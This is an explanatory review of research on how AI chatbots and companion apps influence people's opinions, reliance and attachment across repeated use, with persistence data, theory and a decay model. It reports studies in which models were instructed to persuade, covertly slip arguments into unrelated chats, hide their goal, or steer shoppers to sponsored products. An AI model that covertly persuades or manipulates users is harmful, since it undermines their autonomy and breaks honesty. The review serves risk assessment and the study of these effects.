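# Measuring how AI influences people over weeks and months of use

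## What cumulative influence is and why one conversation cannot show it

Cumulative influence is the change that a whole series of interactions with an AI produces in a person, compared with what would have happened without them. The interactions might be everyday questions to a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, or long talks on a companion app, which is built for ongoing personal or romantic conversation with an AI character. Many experiments have tested whether chatbots can change people's minds, and they have found that chatbots can. But nearly all of those experiments cover a single session, meaning one continuous conversation.

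Participants in such experiments are usually paid to argue about a policy for around nine minutes with a chatbot they have never used before. An ordinary user may go back to the same assistant every day for a year. In that time the assistant may store facts about them, they may come to trust it (or stop trusting it), and an argument from March can come up again in June. They may also grow bored, notice a slant and start skimming. A nine-minute conversation is too short for any of this to happen. The effect after a year could be larger or smaller than after one conversation, or even reversed if the user comes to resent the slant.

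### The standard survey experiment

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from one experimental design. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used it with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants first rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a percentage-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a treatment or control group. Those in the treatment group talked for 2 to 10 turns with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. These conversations averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes, although participants could collect their fee after the second turn. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again, and the researchers subtracted the control group's mean final rating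 from the treatment group's. The difference was 9.4 points for the average condition.

That gap is the single-session effect, which is the average change caused by one conversation, measured within minutes of its end. The participants were paid British adults, the model was instructed to persuade them, and the researchers chose the topic. Everyday use can differ in all of these ways.

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a gap between the two groups to the persuasive conversation. If chance alone decides who has that conversation, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to ask about, so a gap that opens afterwards must come from the conversation or from luck. Heavy and light users of a companion app, by contrast, may differ from the start, because lonelier people may use the app more. This problem is called confounding, and it occurs when AI use and an outcome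 are linked because something else drives both. The control group also keeps researchers from crediting the chatbot with every change between the first rating and the second, since people give slightly different answers when asked twice.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within a group. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25 points, a 5-point shift is 0.2 SD, enough to move a person from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution past about 8% of the others. The converted figure depends on how much the group's opinions vary, so in a group with an SD of 10 points, the same 5-point shift is 0.5 SD.

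Every estimate has a margin of error. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Support on a set of three immigration questions rose by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, relative to people who watched an unrelated video. The standard error of 0.027 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.42, well above zero. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. An interval that includes zero rules out only the effects beyond its ends, so a small effect may still exist. For example, an interval of plus or minus 0.04 SD is too wide to reliably distinguish a drift of 0.01 SD a week from zero, but that drift would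 add up to about half an SD if it continued for a year.

### Persistence, level and slope

Chen and colleagues followed up with their participants five weeks later. The effect had shrunk to 0.206 points, about 57% of its original size. That share is the effect's persistence, or how much of it remains at a later date with no further contact. Persistence is useful to know, but it describes what happens after one conversation, and a daily user never goes five weeks without another.

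Cumulative influence also can't be calculated by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations. A gain of 9.4 points a day for a year would come to more than 3,400 points on a scale that stops at 100, so at some point later conversations must add less than the first one did. How much less depends on how fast effects fade between conversations and on whether people tire of the argument or grow to like its source. Formal models of build-up and decay express these factors as equations.

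To measure cumulative influence, researchers need a panel study, in which they question the same people in several rounds, called waves. They also need a comparison group, followed over the same weeks, that uses either no AI or a neutral version of the same assistant. The first comparison measures the influence of having the assistant, and the second measures only the influence of whatever the researchers changed in it.

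The timing of the measurements also matters. Suppose three groups rate their support for a policy every week. One group uses a neutral assistant, and the other two use assistants that favour the policy in different ways. The scores in this example are invented.

| Week | Neutral assistant | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 56 | 51 |
| 2 | 50 | 56 | 52 |
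| 3 | 50 | 56 | 53 |
| 4 | 50 | 56 | 54 |
| 5 | 50 | 56 | 55 |
| 6 | 50 | 56 | 56 |

A researcher who measured only in week 6 would find A and B equally influential, each 6 points above neutral. One who stopped after week 1 would find A six times as influential as B. Assistant A produced a level difference, which appears early and stays the same size. Assistant B produced a slope difference, which grows or shrinks with each further contact, and in this case it grew. If both patterns held until week 12, A's users would still be 6 points above neutral, while B's would be 12 points above.

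Even A's flat line has two possible explanations. The first conversation may have caused the whole effect, which then lasted, or each week's conversation may be replacing what faded since the last one. To find out, researchers would have to cut off contact for some of A's users and keep measuring them.

Long studies also lose participants, which is called attrition. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, at most 3.5% of participants dropped out between assignment and the final rating. Chen and colleagues got back 3,412 of their 5,198 participants after five weeks, a loss of about a third. Attrition does the most damage when it is differential, meaning that the groups lose different numbers or kinds of people. For example, if everyone who finds a gushing chatbot irritating quits the study, the remaining participants will like it more than the original group did.

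### Whether the argument reaches the user at all

In a survey experiment, treated participants see the argument because researchers show it to them. Chen and colleagues, following the political scientist John Zaller, split persuasion into two steps, because a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. They point out that most research on AI persuasion covers only acceptance. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, make the same criticism of survey experiments, which measure persuasiveness "conditional on a persuasive conversation taking place".

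That condition may rarely hold. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, which he calls the "easy" part. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how far people would sustain long, fact-heavy political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Usage data lend some support to these doubts. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. If a conversation moves people by 9 points but only one user in twenty ever has such a conversation, the average user moves by less than half a point.

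Researchers report two effects when some participants never encounter the AI behavior being studied. Suppose they randomly assign 1,000 people to an assistant that argues for a policy whenever the subject comes up, and another 1,000 to the ordinary version. Half of the first group never discuss the subject. At the end, the first group's average support for the policy is 2 points higher than the second's. This difference is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not people were exposed to what was intended. Dividing the 2 points by one half, the share of people whom the assignment exposed, gives 4 points. This is the complier effect, the estimated effect on people who were exposed because of their assignment.

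The division assumes that the altered assistant had no effect on people who never encountered the argument. Random assignment does not protect a direct comparison between the 500 exposed people and the control group, because those 500 selected themselves by what they chose to talk about.

The intent-to-treat effect is the relevant number for someone worried about what a company could achieve by quietly changing its chatbot, because it includes the users whom the message missed. The complier effect is closer to what a survey experiment estimates, but it still counts a person who met one argument and a person who met thirty as equally exposed. To distinguish between them, a study has to measure the dose, which is how much exposure each person gets, such as minutes of use or number of persuasive conversations.

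### Opinions, reliance and attachment

So far "influence" has meant a change in opinions and beliefs, such as agreeing more with a policy or finding a claim more likely to be true. It can also mean reliance on the AI's advice. Reliance is a behavior, and researchers can study it by giving people decisions to make and counting how often they adopt the AI's recommendations, including wrong ones. A third kind of influence is attachment, the person's bond with the AI, which includes whether they miss it when it is unavailable. Researchers often study attachment together with wellbeing, such as how lonely the person feels.

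Evidence about one of these outcomes is not evidence about another. For example, a person can keep the same political opinions but become unwilling to send an email without asking the assistant first. Someone else can be devoted to a companion character but have no interest in its views on tax policy.

In an eight-week field experiment on covert persuasion (arguments slipped into conversations about other things), Velez and colleagues found that users' opinions moved slightly towards the chatbot's side, while their trust in the platform did not measurably change and their willingness to keep using it fell. Using trust as a proxy for persuasion would therefore have missed the shift in opinion, and using willingness to continue would have suggested a shift in the opposite direction. Results on one subject may also not hold for another, even when the outcome measured is the same. *Protecting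 people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarises nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India, in which researchers prompted models to manipulate participants' beliefs and behaviour in areas such as investment and dietary supplements. The models were least successful on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another.

### Why risk assessors measure persuasion

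Those studies were part of a safety programme. AI developers measure persuasion because someone could misuse a sufficiently manipulative model to do harm on a large scale. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among four risks that providers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says the research behind it is at an early stage. The threshold's wording could cover a single sitting or a year of daily use, but the tests that King describes compare attitudes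 before and after an encounter in a controlled lab setting. King warns that the behaviour they record does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

Single-session results can overstate or understate the risk, as Velez and colleagues argue. They overstate it if users rarely raise the subject and would notice an attempt to influence them when a chatbot raises it unprompted. They understate it if familiarity and stored knowledge of the user make a chatbot more convincing, or if repetition adds to the effect. Some evidence weighs against the concern about stored knowledge. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about participants' attitudes and backgrounds, persuasion rose by only 0.43 points on average. But that information came from survey answers, and an assistant could learn much more about someone in a year.

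## Theory: how repeated contact could strengthen or weaken influence

A second conversation with the same assistant could add to the effect of the first, leave it unchanged or undo it. Psychologists have theories that predict each outcome, but they developed most of them by studying advertisements, speeches and human friendships, so applying them to an AI involves some guesswork. Some of the theories predict that influence grows steadily, some that it rises quickly and then levels off, and some that it rises and then falls.

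### Repeating the message

*Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion* (Cacioppo and Petty, 1979) reports two experiments in which people heard the same message several times in a row. In the second, according to *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, 193 students heard an argument for more university funding one, three or five times over headphones. One version promised no rise in tuition, while the other called for a rise of $70 a quarter. The students rated their agreement on a 15-point scale and spent three minutes listing the thoughts they'd had while listening.

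Students agreed more with the message after hearing it three times than after hearing it once, but agreement fell again by the fifth hearing, whichever version they heard. The number of counterarguments they raised fell and then rose. Agreement was unrelated to how many of the arguments they could recall, so they weren't simply learning the message better. Cacioppo and Petty suggest that a few repetitions give people time to think an argument through and see its strengths. After that, in their view, people get bored or feel pushed and start arguing back.

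A chatbot would probably not reach that turning point after three conversations. The students heard an identical recording in one sitting, whereas a chatbot can spread its arguments over months and word them differently each time. Koch (2017), in *Again and again (and again)*, criticises this model and two older ones because they count exposures but ignore the time between them. In Koch's review, a rise followed by a fall is the most common pattern for persuasive messages, but other studies found only a rise, only a fall, no change, or a dip followed by a recovery.

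Spreading the exposures out may remove the curve. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, Skurka and Keating (2024) varied how many advertisements about distracted driving people saw each day for nearly two weeks. Compared with control messages, the advertisements made people think harder and provoked more reactance, the urge to resist a perceived limit on one's freedom to choose, but did not change attitudes. Anger rose steadily with each exposure, and Skurka and Keating found no evidence that any other reaction changed over time.

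Repetition can also make a claim seem true even when nobody argues for it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked them a week later how true each one seemed. The second encounter raised the ratings most, and each further repetition added a little less. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) estimates an average effect of 0.37 SD across 182 studies, after correcting for small studies tending to report larger effects. Rewording a statement did not measurably weaken the effect, which matters for chatbots because they rarely repeat themselves word for word. But only 16 of the 366 estimates involved rewording. The effect shrank to 0.10 SD when people had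 judged a statement's truth when they first encountered it.

The trivia ratings never fell with repetition, perhaps because trivia has no obvious persuasive purpose. In an experiment by Koch and Zerback, people read a newspaper interview that repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition directly made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their trust in the source. If the same happens with chatbots, the point at which repetition starts to weaken their influence depends less on the number of repetitions than on when users begin to suspect a motive.

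### Trust, closeness and dependence

Influence could also grow because the user's relationship with the assistant changes, even if the assistant never makes the same argument twice. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of research and found that credible sources generally persuade more than less credible ones, although under some conditions they persuade less. If months of good answers about recipes and tax forms make an assistant more credible, its tenth political argument could change a user's views more than its first. Influence would then grow faster over time, until a serious mistake damaged the user's trust.

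Some evidence suggests that trust builds with use. During the four weeks before Velez and colleagues switched on their persuasive chatbot, users' average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The rise was small, though, and there was no comparison group of people who didn't use the platform. Lee and See argued in a 2004 review, cited in *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), that trust in an automated system depends on what it does, how it works and why it was built. A user could therefore be satisfied with an assistant's answers for a year and then learn something that raises doubts about its purpose.

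Closeness may develop on a different schedule. Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, holds that people become close by revealing more about themselves, on more topics and in more personal detail. According to the textbook website A First Look, the theory predicts that people disclose rapidly at first, then quickly slow down as they reach more private matters. Most relationships stall before they become stably intimate. By this theory, closeness to an AI should rise quickly and then level off.

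Altman and Taylor described people confiding in each other, which a chatbot can only imitate. Even so, Skjuve and colleagues (2022), in *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, found a mostly similar process when they interviewed 25 users of the companion app Replika over 12 weeks. Users began to open up at widely different times, and technical problems could end the relationship. In a five-day trial with 992 people, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found that repeated contact changed how close people felt to a model more than personalisation did.

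These findings concern attachment, which would change opinions only if it made users more receptive to the AI's arguments or if their disclosures helped the AI choose better ones. Fabes and colleagues add that an assistant with memory adapts as it learns, so the chatbot at interaction 500 is meaningfully different from the one at interaction 10. Its arguments could become more or less effective even if the user stayed the same.

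Dependence on one adviser could make all of this stronger. Someone who asks an assistant about a rumour, a rash and a ballot measure, and no longer asks friends or reads a newspaper, gives it more chances to persuade and hears fewer objections afterwards. Losing the habit of checking could increase reliance further, so influence would grow slowly at first and then faster. There is little evidence for the whole sequence. Akbulut and colleagues found that seeking advice from an AI can affect people's stated willingness to seek advice from humans, but their five-day study was too short to show that one adviser had replaced the others.

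### Forgetting, boredom and resistance

Forgetting is the most familiar reason that influence might not build up over time. It should weaken an effect whenever contact stops, but effects can also shrink for other reasons. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock describes the possibility that participants first give the answer they think the researchers want, then feel less pressure to do so later. In that case, part of the original effect was never a change of opinion.

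Forgetting can even increase influence. Hovland and Weiss (1951) discuss the "sleeper effect", in which a message changes opinions more after some time has passed than it did immediately. One proposed explanation is that people at first discount a message from a source whose motives they suspect, then remember the message but forget the source. A user who dismisses a claim in March because it came from a chatbot might repeat it in May as something they read somewhere.

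New products also become less interesting. People may try a chatbot out of curiosity, then find its replies predictable and start to skim them or open the app less often. Advertising researchers call a similar decline wearout. Koch reports that it usually means further repetitions add nothing, because people pay less attention to what they already know. Loss of novelty should therefore make influence level off as attention falls. Attachment need not weaken, since a person can enjoy a companion less each week and still miss it more when it is unavailable.

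When people notice a chatbot's motive and resist it, its influence should drop more suddenly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to the same persuasive chatbot. Opinions moved 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and 13.1 points among those who saw only a label stating that the content was AI-generated. They moved 6.3 points when the notice also revealed the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instruction to hide its goal. People who saw this fuller notice also argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder, but the researchers warn that the notice might become less effective as people get used to it.

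Finding out about a persuasion attempt afterwards may do less to weaken its influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a product before learning that the shopping chatbot had been trying to persuade them. The share choosing sponsored products then fell by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and most people kept their choices. Although the study tested purchases, not political opinions, the result suggests that a user who notices a slant in week ten may resist new arguments but keep the views they had already accepted.

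Outside the experiment, users also hear from other people, the news and perhaps a rival chatbot. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) quote earlier work by Chong and Druckman, who found that when competing messages arrive at different times, the earlier arguments tend to fade from mind and people usually give more weight to recent ones. An assistant's influence should therefore weaken after users hear the other side. For the same reason, the assistant could gain influence if it is the last source someone consults before voting.

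Influence can also weaken as opinions near the end of the scale. A person who rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can raise that rating by only 10 points, however good the next argument is. And if the easily persuaded change their minds in the first few weeks, most of the people left to persuade will be those who resist.

### A model of build-up and decay

A simple equation combines new influence with the fading of old influence:

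influence now = r × influence last week + p × d

Influence here means the gap, in points, between users and a comparison group. Each week, a share r of the previous week's influence remains, and each of p persuasive contacts adds d points. If r is 0.8 and users were 10 points above the comparison group last week, they start this week 8 points above it, and new contacts add to that.

If r, p and d never change, influence grows until each week's gain equals that week's loss. Call this long-run level L. Once influence has reached it, this week's value equals last week's, so L = r × L + p × d. Moving r × L to the left gives L × (1 − r) = p × d, and therefore:

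L = p × d / (1 − r)

Measured retention varies widely, from 57% after five weeks in the study by Chen and colleagues to 14% at the follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). As an illustration, suppose that 40% of an effect survives a month, that the effect fades at a constant rate, and that a person has one conversation a week with a 10-point effect. A month is about 4.3 weeks, and 0.81^4.3 is about 0.4, so r is about 0.81. With p = 1 and d = 10, the long-run level is 10 / 0.19, or about 53 points.

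That is implausible because someone who started at 50 on a 100-point scale would end at 103, and one chat a week would turn a firm opponent at 20 into a clear supporter at 73. Repeated ads can also lose their effect, which is known as wearout, and this would not happen if persuasion accumulated in this way.

One fault is that d is constant, so the fiftieth conversation has as much effect as the first. Suppose instead that each conversation moves people one-fifth of the remaining distance to the top of the scale. For someone starting at 50, the first conversation still adds 10 points, but later ones add less, and the long-run level is about 28 points instead of 53. Boredom or resistance would lower it further.

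A constant rate of decay is also doubtful. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a study in which 2,588 people received one or three messages about climate change. A week later, 32% of the effect remained after one message and 83% after three, although three messages had not persuaded people more than one did. By week eight the difference had closed, with 6% to 8% of people still persuaded. If all these figures are shares of the original effect, fading at the first week's rate would have left 0.01% of the single-message effect by week eight and 23% of the three-message effect. Fading therefore slowed after one message and sped up after three, so no single value of r fits either group.

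Small errors in r also cause large errors in the predicted long-run level. Suppose that half of the original 10 points came from participants trying to please the researchers, and that the 4 points remaining after a month are all real change. Then 80% of the 5 points of real change survived, so r is about 0.95 and the long-run level becomes 5 / 0.05, or 100 points. The measurements are still 10 points at first and 4 a month later, but the prediction has nearly doubled. One follow-up survey is therefore a weak basis for predicting the effect of a year's use.

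The model's long-run level is much lower when contacts are rare and weak. Participants whom Velez and colleagues assigned to the covert chatbot averaged between 1.8 and 3.0 conversations that mentioned its topic in eight weeks, or about 0.2 to 0.4 a week. If p is 0.3, d is 1 point for a passing remark and r is still 0.81, the long-run level is 0.3 / 0.19, or about 1.6 points.

| Time | One 10-point contact a week | 0.3 one-point contacts a week |
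|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Week 2 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Week 4 | 30 | 0.9 |
| Week 8 | 43 | 1.3 |
| Week 12 | 48 | 1.5 |
| Long run | 53 | 1.6 |

Constant effects are more plausible in the right-hand column, where users stay far from the end of the scale and encounter the remarks too rarely to get bored of them. The result still depends on r. At a weekly retention of 0.95, the same rare remarks would build up to 6 points, but would take more than three months to get halfway there. An eight-week study would capture about four-fifths of the eventual effect if r were 0.81, but only about a third if it were 0.95.

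### Telling the mechanisms apart

Suppose users' opinions shift for three weeks and then stop. If forgetting is cancelling out new shifts, users who stop using the assistant should drift back toward their original opinions. If answers are reaching the end of the measurement scale, people who began near that end should level off first, while those who began further away keep moving.

Boredom and resistance are harder to separate because both make users less receptive. New arguments should make bored users more receptive, but users who distrust the assistant's motives should resist those too. Asking users to list their thoughts, as Cacioppo and Petty did, would also help tell the two apart, since bored people's minds wander and suspicious people argue back. If competing information is weakening the assistant's influence, users' opinions should move away from its position in the weeks when they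 meet opposing arguments elsewhere, even if they use the assistant as much as before.

If influence keeps growing, researchers could compare how well a familiar assistant and an unfamiliar one persuade different users with the same argument, on a subject the familiar assistant has never raised. Trust and closeness should give the familiar assistant an advantage on a new subject, but repetition of earlier arguments does not. An obvious factual error would help distinguish trust from closeness, because it should damage trust in the assistant's answers more than affection for it. If users are becoming dependent on the assistant, they should consult fewer other sources before their opinions shift, and some of the shift should reverse if they start consulting those sources again.

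## Single-conversation experiments with later follow-ups

Researchers who questioned people again days or months after a single conversation with an AI have usually found that at least part of the effect remained. The remaining share ranges from about a seventh to all of the effect, but the studies differed in subject, time to follow-up and method of calculating the share.

### Conspiracy beliefs and the first claim of durability

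The idea that a chatbot can change minds lastingly owes much to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo gave them evidence against that particular theory. A control group talked to the AI about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% (for example, from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale), and the effect was still present two months later.

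*Science* later warned readers, in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, that the screening rules in the researchers' code did not match those in the article, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that their corrected results had the same direction, statistical significance and approximate size as the originals. In the corrected data, which Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, only the first of the two experiments tested whether the effect lasted, with follow-ups at 10 days and two months. That experiment had 748 participants after screening, out of 2,094 across both.

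Later trials have supported the immediate drop in belief more firmly than its persistence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 points among people who discussed their theory with an AI, and by 1.4 points in a control group. A single tailored message lowered belief by 10.3 points more than the control did, so most of the effect did not depend on having a conversation.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested dialogues about events that were still in the news, including the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. About a month later, people who'd had a debunking dialogue scored 3.3 points lower than controls on a 100-point measure of conspiracy beliefs in general. The confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 6.6 points, so the lasting effect could range from negligible to fairly substantial. The researchers also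 found no significant sleeper effect on other conspiracy beliefs.

### Political opinions after a month or more

In the first of their three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. The first conversation's effect was 36% of its immediate size, and the effect of the second, which drew on a wider set of issues, was 42%. Both figures include only people who answered both surveys.

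Opinions about presidential candidates moved less to begin with. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans spend about six minutes discussing the 2024 election with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved roughly 2 to 4 points towards that candidate on a 100-point scale, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More than a month later, 84% of participants returned, and Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the change had lasted. A commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, cites this as evidence that such shifts are not too volatile to matter. However, other calculations from the same data suggest that only about a quarter of the change lasted.

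The follow-up to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers a much longer period, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. In the original experiments, AI models and skilled humans argued for the same UK policies. In September 2026 the researchers contacted all 4,055 participants again, and 2,782 (69%) gave their opinions once more. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the share left could be between about 3% and 26%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the immediate effect. The researchers also did not preregister the follow-up, meaning they did not publish their plan for it in advance.

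The same project measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. When the researchers gave participants a new £1 and asked again about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The AI's lead over the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4 (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so probably no more than a third of it remained. People who had given before may have felt that they'd done their share, in which case the result is weak evidence of whether they still thought well of the charity.

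### Two-week follow-ups

Some effects have shown no fading, though over much shorter delays. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a neutral chatbot. After 14 to 16 days, 47 participants (89%) rated the acts again.

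Teng and colleagues' figures don't establish their claim that the effect strengthened over the two weeks. When the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings on a nine-point scale fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings of the control scenarios fell by the same 0.17 points between the conversation and the follow-up, so the effect relative to the control did not change. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the effect was about a fifth larger at the follow-up, but that comparison includes only 26 people and the change was not statistically significant.

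Another weakness of the design is that ratings might have shifted even without the chatbot's influence. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, so both shifts were towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation.

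*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports another experiment, in which GPT-4 lowered participants' confidence in their political beliefs when researchers instructed it to, but did not raise their confidence when they asked it to. The drop persisted for up to 21 days. Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and put the drop at about 4 percentage points, with the second survey 10 to 21 days after the first. They count 1,293 adults who completed both surveys, while the other abstract gives a sample of 1,968. If 1,968 people took the first survey, about 66% returned for the second. Neither abstract states what share of the initial drop remained at the second survey, and lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean that people changed sides.

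*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an even more stable result. A conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the researchers calculated that 102% of the effect remained after 14 days. The study had 400 participants. If all of them answered the first two surveys, the total number of responses implies that about 346 answered the last one. The study detected no decay, but the confidence interval for the change between the two measurements is wide enough to include a loss of about half the effect.

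Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by running two separate tests. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) tests whether people still differ from a neutral group after two weeks, and separately tests whether that difference has changed since the conversation.

### Why the shares differ

The table lists the studies for which a share can be calculated, from shortest to longest delay. It includes the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues.

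| Study | Outcome | Delay | Share of effect left | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 14 days | 102% | about 87% |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments | 14–16 days | about 100% (leniency), 120% (strictness) | 89% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | UK policy opinions | 1 month | 36% and 42% | not given in main text |
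| Chen and colleagues | US immigration opinions | 5 weeks | 57% | 66% |
| Lin and colleagues | Candidate preference | over 1 month | 25% to 34% | 84% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | UK policy opinions | 5–10 months | 14% | 69% |

Delay is the most obvious explanation, but fading probably slows down after the first few weeks. If 40% of an effect survived each month, about 1% would be left after five months and 0.01% after ten. The experiment with expert persuaders found that 14% remained, and even the bottom of its interval, about 3%, is higher than both. This is another reason to distrust a decay model with a constant rate. An average of 40% remaining is also ambiguous, because everyone may have kept 40% of their change, or 40% of people may have kept all of it while the rest went back to their old view.

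Some effects fade within days, and delay can't explain why. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats who talked for five minutes with a chatbot about how Republicans think felt warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had faded a week later. The researchers point out that people have built up such feelings over years, and that the media presumably reinforces them every day. By contrast, someone who has changed their mind about an obscure conspiracy theory may not hear it defended again for months.

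That explanation is plausible, but the studies also differ in their models, participants and delays, so comparisons within one study are safer. Teng and colleagues also asked how severely the wrongdoer should be punished. After two weeks, the chatbot still affected judgments of immorality, but its overall effect on the punishment answers had disappeared. The same people answered both questions after the same conversations and the same delay, so the difference must come from the questions or from chance, given how few people took part.

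Older research also suggests that opinions last longer when people have weighed the arguments carefully. The researchers who compared AI with expert humans thought the AI's long, rapid messages might leave people less time to do this, which could make its effects fade faster. But the share of the effect that remained was at least as large for the AI as for the humans.

#### How researchers calculate the share

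In the study by Lin and colleagues, the share of the effect that persisted depends heavily on how it is calculated. The simplest method is to divide the gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups at follow-up by the original gap. For candidate preference, this gives 26%, and the gap at follow-up was not significantly different from zero.

Their main method instead follows individuals. Call a person's rating before the conversation t0, the rating just after it t1, and the rating at the follow-up t2. The researchers fitted this equation:

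t2 − t0 = b0 + b1 × (t1 − t0) + b2 × t0

The number b1 is the share of each person's immediate change that remained at follow-up. It was 0.34, so someone who moved 10 points during the study was about 3.4 points from their starting position a month later. Lin and colleagues prefer this method because it is more sensitive. In 400 simulated datasets where part of the effect persisted, it detected the persistence 85% of the time, compared with 41% for the direct comparison.

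The drawback of the extra sensitivity is that b1 includes every change, whatever caused it. Some people may have changed their ratings because the survey made them think harder about the election, and would have done so whichever chatbot they talked to. Lin and colleagues consider confounding unlikely, since only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. Still, the two methods gave very different results for vote choice. By the individual method, 63% of the change in people's intention to vote for Trump persisted, but the gap between the groups fell from 2.2 percentage points just after the conversations to 0.04 points at the follow-up. For voting for Harris, the individual method gives 50%, but the gap between the groups hardly shrank, from 3.1 points to 3.0. The intervals around the later gaps extend about 2.6 points either side, so the direct comparison is too imprecise to show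 that the individual method is wrong, and it gives little independent support for any particular share.

The choice of control variables also affects estimates of persistence. Lin and colleagues added the starting rating, t0, as a control after preregistering the analysis, because without it the two changes can be related for purely statistical reasons. The estimated share of the change in Harris supporters' likelihood of voting that persisted was 39% with this control and 55% without it.

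#### Who comes back

People interested in the subject may be more likely both to answer a second survey and to remember the arguments. Lin and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming that everyone who failed to return had reverted fully to their original opinion. For candidate preference, this lowered the share that persisted from 34% to 25%. They found no evidence that one group was more likely to return than the other. In the comparison with expert persuaders, return rates also did not differ between AI and human conversations, and the AI's lead remained under calculations that bounded the missing people's possible answers. Similar return rates make the comparison between groups more trustworthy, but they can't show that people who didn't return kept as much of their change as those who did.

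### Persistence is not accumulation

These experiments show that some effects outlast the conversation. The researchers who ran the expert comparison argue that a gap that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness or inattention, since people have little reason to repeat an answer just to please someone ten months after first giving it.

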